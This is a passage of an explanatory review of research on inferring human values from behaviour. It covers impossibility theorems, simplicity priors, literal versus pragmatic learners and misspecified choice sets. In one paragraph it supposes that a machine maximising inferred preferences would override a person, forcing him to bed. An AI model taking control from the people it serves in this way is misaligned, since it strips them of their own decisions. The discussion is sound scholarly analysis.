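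For example, suppose someone with β = 1 can either have a biscuit now, or take a walk now and reach a garden at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, they choose the walk 88% of the time, so the walk plus 0.9 times the garden must be worth 2 points more than the biscuit. Most of that value could come from either the walk or the garden. Now suppose someone with the same β and reward function but a discount factor of 0.5 chooses the walk half the time, so the two options are worth the same to them. Giving the garden 0.4 less weight has removed 2 points, so the garden is worth 5 points and the walk is worth 2.5 less than the biscuit.

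Nobody can adjust a person's discount factor, so in practice this method needs two people who want the same things, or one person in two different environments. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

### When people discount hyperbolically

These results assume exponential discounting. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what a learner can infer from people whose preferences change over time.

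Besides Naive and Sophisticated people, they describe a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan. Suppose joining a gym and exercising looks worthwhile in advance, but exercising no longer does when the time comes. A Naive person joins but doesn't exercise, a Sophisticated person never joins, and a resolute person joins and exercises.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the correct model of a Naive or Sophisticated person, including their Boltzmann noise, can recover the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. Unlike ordinary potential shaping, this form can change which policies are optimal. In nearly every environment where tasks always end, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds whenever the exponential discount factor differs from the weight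 the person gives to a one-step delay, which is 0.5 when k = 1.

Suppose, for example, that a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 chooses the walk half the time and the biscuit half the time. The walk plus half the garden's value is then worth as much as the biscuit. The garden could be worth 5 points and the walk 2.5 less than the biscuit, or the garden could be worth −5 and the walk 2.5 more than the biscuit. A machine planning with a discount factor of 0.9 would recommend the walk in the first case and the biscuit in the second, by 2 points each time.

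This is a serious limitation, because the usual reason for modelling impatience is to help people act more patiently. Knowledge from outside the behaviour can resolve the ambiguity. For example, a designer who knows that the walk is worth 0 and the biscuit 1 can infer that the garden is worth 2.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In all these results, the learner knows how the person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner without this knowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

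Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, the function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

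Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is one line. For any reward function R and any policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π.

They also describe three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can construct from the policy alone. The man who would like to be asleep by eleven can illustrate them. In a simplified version of his case, he chooses each evening whether to eat dinner or skip it, and at eleven whether to go to bed or stay up. He always eats and always stays up.

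| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising that reward would want |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats and stays up whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for eating and for staying up, 0 for the alternatives | Dinner and a late night |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for eating and for staying up, 0 for the alternatives | No dinner and an early night |
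| Reasonable: chooses well at dinner but gives in to temptation at night | 1 for eating and for going to bed, 0 for the alternatives | Dinner and an early night |

Every row predicts that he will eat and stay up, so the learner keeps whatever odds it starts with, as it did with the reliable and contrary tea-drinkers. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the paper, makes the same point about all such explanations.

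Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either. Adding walls to Amin and Singh's maze reveals more of the agent's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the whole policy. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### How badly a machine could do

If a machine has to act without knowing R, how large could its mistakes be? Armstrong and Mindermann answer with a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards. The regret of a policy is the best expected reward available under R minus what the policy achieves. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which

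regret ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function)

The bound comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Let M be the largest possible regret, and take a reward function R for which the best policy earns M points more than the worst. If the machine's policy earns within M/2 of the best, it earns at least M/2 more than the worst. The worst policy under R is the best under −R, so the machine's regret under −R is at least M/2.

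For a single choice between tea and coffee, with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always serves tea has this regret if tea is worth −1 and coffee 1. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in that case, and the same if the values are reversed.

The bound covers every conceivable reward function, including ones that no human has, so it doesn't predict how a machine would do with an ordinary person. The bound also wasn't especially new. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought that transferring the theorem from Everitt and colleagues had taken little work. Another complained that the paper had no human data and that existing methods perform well despite the ambiguity. Good performance is a reasonable defence of methods that copy a skill, but it doesn't show what a person values.

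### Why simpler explanations don't settle the matter

The degenerate pairs seem contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. The paper's main contribution is to argue that this doesn't work here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability.

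Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has 1,000,000 bits, and the code that applies a planner to a reward function has 100 bits. Adding that code to a program for any compatible pair gives a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The greedy pair, one of the degenerate pairs, needs only the policy, an instruction to give 1 point for whatever the policy does, and an instruction to pick the highest reward. If the two instructions take 100 bits, this pair has at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

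Reversing someone's values also adds little complexity. If −p is the planner that does what p would do with the opposite reward function, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So even if the learner had the man's true pair, (p, R), the pair with opposite values, (−p, −R), would fit his behaviour equally well and be about as short to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these constructions take only a little code. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and they give three reasons for it.

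- **Biases need a lot of detail.** In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to specify the size of such effects for each person.
- **People disagree about what counts as a mistake.** Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one answer therefore adds information that the policy doesn't contain.
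- **Nobody has found a simple method.** Philosophers and economists have tried for a very long time to extract people's real preferences from their behaviour.

### Testing the argument

A serious objection to the conjecture is that the true pair may be very complex, but so is the policy, and the pair might still be the shortest way to produce it. The extra information in the pair doesn't have to make it longer. A short formula can generate a million digits of pi, although the digits alone don't show which of the many possible formulas produced them. Similarly, a program that contains a person's real wants and biases might be the most compact description of everything they do.

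The proved results would then still allow Occam's razor to work. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. Twenty bits are negligible in a program of a million bits, but they make the shorter explanation about a million times as probable. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, the prior would strongly favour it, and showing that the rivals are "about as short" doesn't rule this out. One of the NIPS reviewers raised a related problem with the submitted version, whose results became weaker as a constant grew, with no upper limit given for that constant. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, which seems right if the conjecture is true. Without the conjecture, the paper shows only that simplicity can't be relied on to find the right answer.

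The choice of programming language also matters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true pair. No simplicity measure based on that language would favour the degenerate pairs, but its designer would already need to know the true pair. A less extreme language, with short words for temptation and forgetting, would build in weaker assumptions about people.

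They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has at least one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures, such as one that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

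Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where it doesn't seem to cause a problem. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe with empty starting conditions and a law that lists everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds by comparing general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer can use either theory, because their predictions are identical. Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict the same behaviour, but a machine will act very differently depending on which set of wants it pursues.

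This answers the objection only in part, since scientists also care which laws are true. Moreover, physical laws may really be separate from starting conditions, whereas the brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function. If so, even a perfect search for the simplest program wouldn't produce a planner and a reward function, and someone would have to decide which parts of the program to count as values.

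### Evidence beyond choices

Armstrong and Mindermann let the learner see only the policy. What people say is also behaviour, so it is not a separate kind of evidence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, included speech in what he called the "easy goal inference problem" in 2015. In this problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. Christiano argued that even with these advantages, finding a reasonable approximation of what the person wants was an open problem.

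Christiano argued that a learner can improve its predictions without learning what counts as a mistake. Even a perfect model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano thought a simple model of error could be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to settle it.

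Looking inside a person's head might reveal more than their behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and he has been betting confidently. Alice may call because she wants to win the money and thinks the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks his confidence means he has the two cards. These two explanations of the same call give her exactly opposite reward functions.

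If we could read Alice's thoughts as a program, we might see whether she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she expects to win, or judges Bob's confidence and calls when she expects to lose. Her call alone cannot distinguish these explanations. But reading the program would help only if we knew what its parts meant, for example that one quantity was her estimate of winning. A learner with brain data would therefore still need an assumption about which brain activity represents a want.

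### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning claims about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

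In this sense, the three earlier views all rest on normative assumptions. A positive β means that people tend to choose what is better for them, which rules out the anti-greedy planner. The teaching view adds the assumption that people want the learner to know the truth. The third view also assumes that giving in to a doughnut is a mistake, but avoiding the doughnut shop is not. These assumptions may be sensible, but a good fit to behaviour can't confirm them, because a degenerate pair fits just as well.

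The wrong normative assumption can be dangerous. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two theories about mistakes. One is that people drink coffee although they would rather not. The other is that people avoid heroin by mistake, since someone who tried it would then act as if they wanted it. Both theories can fit everything people do, given suitable planners.

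Even if a machine correctly separates a man's values from his mistakes and classifies staying up late as a mistake, it can score higher by forcing him to go to bed than by leaving the choice to him. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. Nothing in their planner or reward function represents a person's right to make their own decisions, so a designer would have to add it.

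### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored how much a designer has to assume in practice by trying to assume as little as possible and learn the planner from data.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The theorem still applies under this assumption, because a person who maximises R in every task behaves exactly like one who minimises −R in every task. So they tried two more assumptions. One was that the designer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The other was that the person is close to optimal.

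A neural network served as the planner. It took a map and a reward function as inputs and produced a policy, and its structure imitated the repeated calculation in the Bellman equation. Every step was differentiable, so gradient descent could fit the network to behaviour when the rewards were known, or fit the rewards to behaviour once the network was trained.

The researchers trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. When no rewards were known, they first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, used it to guess the rewards in 8,000 tasks, and then adjusted the planner and the guesses together.

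The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of simulated people included optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, as well as naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score was the true reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

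| How the network treated the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner started near optimal, then learned with the rewards | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with the rewards, no starting point | 2.6% |

Both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without a normative assumption, the learner inferred almost useless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what people would do. When the person was optimal, it predicted 72.4% of their actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. A designer who compared these two learners only on their predictions would therefore pick the one that had learned the rewards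 less well.

The researchers then replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that assumed a near-optimal person. For an optimal person, this scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards and 88.5% for the one that started near optimal. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for all five kinds of biased people without noise, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy "dwarfed" the benefit of learning people's biases.

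That conclusion slightly underrates learning. For Boltzmann-rational people, the exact calculation scored 8.7%, while both learned planners scored about 91%. Across all 12 kinds of people, the exact calculation averaged 71.9%, well below either learned planner. An exact calculation that allowed for noise might have closed much of that gap. The tasks also favoured simple assumptions, because a machine could do well just by finding the best square, and a biased person who acted without noise often ended up there anyway.

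Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. They recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know, and they note that the people in their experiments were simulated. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the approach as a promising first try. Its main weakness is the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. A designer may be fairly sure what someone wants in chess, and could learn from their games how they plan and what mistakes they make. But the same person may make quite different mistakes when deciding how late to stay up or how to treat a friend, and those decisions reveal more about their values.

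## Is it safer to assume that people are teaching or that they are not?

The teaching view assumes that the person wants the learner to know the truth, which can easily be wrong in practice. Someone loading a dishwasher in front of a household robot may be showing it where the glasses go, or may just want to get the dishes done. The robot usually can't tell which, and the same person's aim may change from one day to the next. Milli and Dragan therefore asked which assumption does less harm when it is false.

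### Two mistakes about teaching

In the grass example, after seeing a woman keep to the pavement, a literal learner assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being off limits, and a pragmatic learner assigns 4/5. The literal learner is right if she was only walking to her goal, and the pragmatic learner is then too confident. If she was teaching, the pragmatic learner is right and the literal learner is too cautious.

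The table gives the log loss, −ln P(truth), for each of the four pairings of human and learner, averaged over the two possibilities about the grass. A lower loss is better.

| Human | Learner | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0.313 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.340 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.477 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.514 |

The learner has the wrong model of the human in the second and fourth rows, and it does much worse in the fourth. Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings rank in this order, apart from ties, in every game where the human and the learner share a payoff.

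### The proof

Let U(H, R) be the payoff when the human follows strategy H and the learner follows strategy R. It can be the reward the learner goes on to earn or the accuracy of its guess. H₀ is the literal human. The literal learner, R₀, is the best response to her, meaning that no other learner would get a higher payoff with H₀. The pedagogic human, H₁, adapts to R₀, and the pragmatic learner, R₁, is the best response to H₁. The ranking then takes three steps:

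1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to a human who teaches.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching does at least as well with a literal learner as not teaching.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to a human who doesn't teach.

The proof requires the learner to respond perfectly to the human it expects, but it requires little of the human. She can be forgetful or clumsy, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't leave the literal learner worse off than if she had simply pursued the reward. The same argument works at higher levels of reasoning about each other, for example if the human teaches a pragmatic learner and a more sophisticated learner expects that.

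The theorem also requires the learner to maximise the same payoff that is used for scoring. It doesn't apply to the earlier discussion of the grass example, which scored learners by their average belief in the truth. A learner maximising that score would put all its belief on the likelier answer, and neither the literal nor the pragmatic learner does this. So the ranking still holds even though, on that score, a pragmatic learner with a literal human gets 0.70 and the literal pair gets 0.67.

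### What "safer" means here

A designer has to choose a learner without knowing which kind of human it will meet. The theorem compares two mistakes, but its ranking also shows that the literal learner has the better worst case. The literal learner's lower payoff is U(H₀, R₀), which it gets with a literal human, and the pragmatic learner can do no better with that human.

Which assumption is better on average depends on how often people teach. The simulated results from the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues follow the ranking exactly. Expecting teaching raised the success rate by 22 percentage points when the human taught and lowered it by 7 when she didn't. In that game, the pragmatic learner therefore does better on average if the chance of meeting a teacher is above 7/29, or about 24%. In the grass example, the threshold is about 57%. So the theorem alone doesn't show that literal learners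 are better on average.

### A test with human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan's experiment makes a stronger case for the literal learner. They reused demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from people crossing a grid of coloured tiles, either just for points or also to show a partner which colours were safe. Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people and paid them two cents a point. Each learner used a demonstration to select the most probable of eight possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right one time in eight.

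The literal learner assumed that the walkers were Boltzmann-rational, and the pragmatic learner assumed that they behaved like the step-by-step teacher in Ho and colleagues' 2018 model. Both models used the settings that Ho and colleagues found best matched the demonstrations, which should have helped the pragmatic learner.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic learner will do better than the literal one when people are teaching, but the literal learner was slightly more accurate. That difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that the literal learner is better with teachers. Still, expecting teaching had no measurable benefit in the one case where it should have helped.

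When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the models exactly, the pragmatic learner did best with teachers, which matches the theory. The first step of the proof failed with real people because the pragmatic learner was the best response to a model of a teacher, and the people didn't behave like that model.

### Looking for the cause

One possible reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always do it. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who played only for points, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest didn't, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

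In another model, each person can switch at every step between teaching and simply pursuing the reward. An action comes from the pedagogic model with probability α, and otherwise from the literal one. The best single value of α for everyone was 0.5, but individuals varied a lot, with some clustering towards each end. The pragmatic learner still got 97% right when every simulated person had an α of 0.5, but it again got 90% when each person had their own α.

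This explains only part of the gap. A pragmatic learner that is right 90% of the time would still beat the literal learner in these simulations, but the pragmatic learner did not beat the literal one with real people. Real teachers must differ from the model in some other way that hurts the pragmatic learner more, and nobody has identified it. Milli and Dragan take this as the best reason to prefer the literal learner, because a designer can't prepare for deviations that nobody has thought of.

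Giving the pragmatic learner the mixed model is the obvious repair, but it made the learner no more accurate at inferring rewards. This was despite the mixed model predicting people's moves far better than either pure model. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 improved the predictions a lot, probably because the pure models treat some moves that people really make as almost impossible, and mixing in a little of the other model prevents this.

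### Better predictions, worse inferences

That result is possible because predicting behaviour from a reward and inferring a reward from behaviour are different tasks. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with an example of nine observations, recast here in a kitchen. Some cooks want soup and others want salad, and each starts by chopping tomatoes, waiting or washing spinach. Two models agree about the cooks who want soup but disagree about those who want salad.

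| | Tomatoes | Wait | Spinach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, soup | 2 cooks | 1 cook | 0 |
| Observed, salad | 0 | 2 cooks | 4 cooks |
| Both models, soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and predicts the nine actions better than model 2 by a factor of four. It gives them a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033, while model 2 gives them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008.

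Now suppose that a learner sees only the actions and starts with even odds on soup and salad. Under both models, tomatoes prove that the cook wants soup and spinach proves that the cook wants salad, so only the three cooks who wait matter. Model 1 gives soup and salad a probability of 1/2 each after a wait. Model 2 gives soup 1/3 and salad 2/3. Since one of the three wanted soup and two wanted salad, the probabilities of getting all nine cooks right are

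Model 1: (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

Model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 = 0.148

Model 2 makes better inferences even though it is the worse predictor. It is wrong about how often salad-makers wash spinach, but this doesn't make its inferences worse, because washing spinach identifies a cook as a salad-maker however rarely it happens. (The last exponent in the paper is 3, which would give 8/81 and reverse the result. This is an error, since only two of the cooks who waited wanted salad.)

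The example depends on the learner's prior being wrong, since there are twice as many salad-makers as soup-makers in the data. If the learner starts with odds of two to one on salad, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. No model can beat the true one on average if the prior is also right. But designers never have the true model of a person, and an imperfect model can get most of its predictive accuracy from things that don't matter for the inference. For example, it might accurately predict how fast people walk, which reveals little about where they want to go.

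The planner that Shah and colleagues trained without a starting point was a more extreme case of the same problem. Predictive accuracy is still the usual test of a human model. Testing a model's inferences directly requires people whose rewards are already known.

### Pragmatic learners with people who give examples

Milli and Dragan used one set of demonstrations and one model of teaching, and their demonstrators couldn't see and correct the learner's conclusions. Pragmatic learners do much better in several more interactive studies of program synthesis, in which a system writes a program to fit a person's examples.

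In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) asked 48 people to get two robots to reproduce patterns on a 7-by-7 grid by placing a few symbols. There were 17,976 possible patterns, and the robot displayed its best guess after each symbol. One robot was literal and treated all patterns that fitted the symbols as equally likely. The other was pragmatic and inferred which pattern would have led a person to choose those symbols, using the same steps as Bob in the cookie example. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier. Some explained that the pragmatic robot would work out a pattern's size from its corners, while for the literal robot they also had to mark the empty squares outside the pattern.

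In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam et al., 2023), 30 people taught regular expressions, which are rules describing sets of strings, such as "any number of 1s followed by a single 0". When they could give only strings that fitted the rule, they succeeded in 95% of tasks with the pragmatic learner and 48% with the literal one.

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, 2024) then replayed the recorded examples from both studies to both learners, including the learner each person had not been teaching. The table shows the share of targets each learner found.

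| Task | Who people were teaching | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Literal learner | 63.8% | 74.8% |
| Patterns | Pragmatic learner | 15.5% | 91.8% |
| Regular expressions | Literal learner | 28.3% | 88.3% |
| Regular expressions | Pragmatic learner | 13.3% | 81.7% |

Comparing the learners on examples meant for the pragmatic learner is unfair to the literal one, because people stopped giving examples as soon as the pragmatic learner guessed correctly. The examples meant for the literal learner are a fairer test of the two, because people chose them while watching the literal learner's guesses. The pragmatic learner still made better use of them.

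These results conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding that assuming people are teaching brings no benefit even when they are. They are consistent with the theorem, because everyone in these studies was trying to communicate, so the learner could not mistake a literal human for a teacher. Two differences probably explain the conflict. People type an example string only to inform the learner, but they may step across a tile either to teach or just to reach the goal. The literal learners in program synthesis are also a weaker baseline, because they check only whether a program fits the examples, whereas Milli and Dragan's literal learner has a model of how people choose their actions.

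The 2020 study has some evidence for the second explanation. With a simulated teacher, the pragmatic learner needed an average of 3.34 symbols. A learner that did not reason about the teacher but had a handwritten preference for patterns with fewer symbols needed 3.8.

### Weaker forms of pragmatism

A learner can also use part of the teaching assumption without a full model of a teacher. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people write whatever they liked to a robot that was collecting coloured shapes of different values. A literal learner used only the sentiment of each message and the things the message referred to. A pragmatic learner added two rules of thumb. It treated a neutral mention of something, such as "top left", as praise, and it lowered its estimate of the value of any feature the message didn't mention.

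In a live test, 148 people were each paired with one of three learners. The pragmatic learner averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, and the literal learner averaged 34.7% (p = 0.019). Human learners in an earlier round got 44.3%, though they could also see their scores. The two rules assume much less about people than the model in Milli and Dragan's experiment, so they are less likely to fail when someone teaches in an unexpected way.

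*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* also used a weaker kind of pragmatism that doesn't model the teacher, so its learner isn't the R₁ of the proof. With ordinary demonstrators, this learner did much better than the literal learner after 100 demonstrations per goal, but only slightly better after 1,000 (0.73 versus 0.70).

### A learner the person can't correct

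Lazarski and Fisac (2026) reply directly to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a pragmatic robot is safer in a different sense, because it gives the person more control over what happens, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At a certain point, the only way to continue shape A is to put a block at the side. Shape B needs one more block at the side and one on top, in either order. If b is the robot's prior probability for shape A and it assumes a literal human who never errs, then after seeing a block at the side its probability for A is

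b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25 this is only 0.4, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes shape B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes shape B. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants shape A has no move that achieves it. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have shown this by placing a block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games of this kind, where one well-chosen action can settle the goal, the person can steer the pragmatic robot to any goal, regardless of what it believed at the start.

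As Milli and Dragan predict, a pragmatic robot does worse than a literal one if people aren't teaching. Suppose that b = 0.25 is also the true share of people who want shape A. A literal robot always builds B, so it is right 75% of the time whether or not people teach. A pragmatic robot is right 100% of the time if people teach. If they don't, those who want B start at the side half the time and get A, so the pragmatic robot's success rate falls to 62.5%.

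The literal robot fails everyone who wants the less common shape, whatever they do, whereas the pragmatic robot fails people who don't know how it will interpret their behavior, which they can learn. That is a good argument for the pragmatic robot when people use it every day. The argument is much weaker when a system learns from recordings of people who never see what it inferred.

### Making learners easier to teach

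Milli and Dragan suggest changing how people teach instead, since good teaching helps even a literal learner. They propose building robots that are easier to teach, and speculate that simpler robots may be.

The regular-expression study provides the clearest support. When people could also give strings that did not fit the rule, the literal learner's success rate rose from 48% to 97%, about the same as the pragmatic learner's 98%. Richer feedback helped almost as much as a better model of the teacher. But it took more effort, since people still needed more examples with the literal learner and many found it mentally tiring to think of counterexamples.

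The same studies suggest that simple learners may not be the easiest to teach. Pu, Ellis and colleagues found that people taught the pragmatic robot as efficiently as an ideal simulated teacher did, but were significantly less efficient than the simulated teacher when they taught the literal robot. They concluded that people naturally expect a listener to be pragmatic. When Vaithilingam and colleagues' literal learner kept guessing wrong, five participants blamed themselves, and one asked, "Am I doing something wrong?" All five had no trouble teaching the same rule to the pragmatic learner.

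A learner can also help by telling the teacher what it has understood. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a learner that models what the teacher believes it knows. Thirty people taught it a rule for sorting cards, such as "red in one bin, blue in the other". Teachers tend to show cards that illustrate the rule and forget the ones that would rule out alternatives. When this seemed likely, the learner stated the rule it thought the teacher meant and named an alternative that was still possible. People then chose significantly more informative cards than they did with learners that lacked this model, even though those learners could also make two statements at a time. This learner is complex, but if it uses its model of the teacher only to decide what to say, a mistake in the model leads to an unhelpful remark rather than a false belief about the rule.

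Finally, a designer can train the teachers. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance while they practised teaching a robot a movement with only eight demonstrations. The robot's performance improved by 89% on the skill they practised and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen in training. The researchers could tell what a good demonstration looked like because they knew the skill in advance. Nobody knows a person's values in advance in the same way, so a trainer could at most teach people to express themselves more clearly, and would have to avoid suggesting what they ought to want.

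## How wrong beliefs about options, knowledge and time become wrong values

Besides misjudging whether someone is teaching, a learner can make three other mistakes that Steinhardt and Evans discuss. It can be wrong about what the person could have done, what they knew, and what they were planning for. Designers can easily overlook these assumptions because they don't seem to be about psychology. But a learner that models someone's biases perfectly will still misread what they want if it thinks they could have gone to a shop that was shut.

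### The shopper who missed the cheaper pack

When a person doesn't do something that a learner wrongly thinks they could have done, the learner's obvious explanation is that they didn't want to. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plain pack that contains more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

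Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the flashy pack is worth 2 points more to her than the plain pack and that the plain pack is worth 2 points more. If she could choose either pack, then at β = 1 she would choose the flashy one with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A robot that assumes she had this choice will therefore be 88% sure she prefers the flashy pack after seeing her buy it once. After five such purchases, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. But if the flashy pack was the only one available, she would have bought it whatever she preferred, so the robot's belief should have stayed at 50%.

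It can even be unclear whether someone made a choice at all. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back. If this was a reflex, the pilot had no other option, and the blow reveals nothing about his values. Software that labels the actions in the video will already rely on an assumption about whether he chose to hit back. The learner can't correct a wrong assumption by watching more videos, because they don't show what went on in the pilot's head.

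### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by comparing the robot's list of options with the human's real one. The robot's list can be too short or too long, or each list can have options the other lacks. They also ask whether the human could have chosen the best option across both lists. This gives five classes rather than six, because a list that is too short contains nothing the human couldn't have chosen. They leave out cases where the human picks something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot can tell that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

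The researchers tested the five classes on four 20-by-20 grids with lava. The task is to walk from one corner to a goal in the opposite one within 35 steps. The robot knows what the goal is worth but not the value of touching lava or taking an extra step. For each class, the researchers drew 24 random pairs of lists. A simulated human took the best path on their own list, and the robot inferred the reward function twice, first using the human's list and then its own wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong list, so it is negative when the mistake happens to help.

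| Robot's list | Could the human choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so many of these errors made no difference to how well the robot did. Results varied so much that the differences between the first three rows could easily be chance. The last row is clearly worse, although a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of its average.

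The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the best option is on both lists, the human picks it whichever list they have. Swapping the lists therefore turns any loss into an equal gain, and if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is zero. Real errors are probably not balanced this way, because a designer is more likely to include options people never considered than to leave out options they had.

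When the robot's list of options was too long, it also tended to be less sure of the reward function than it should have been, even though a choice from a longer list usually reveals more. The peanut robot is instead too sure, since a shopper with only one option reveals nothing by choosing it.

### Learning the opposite of the truth

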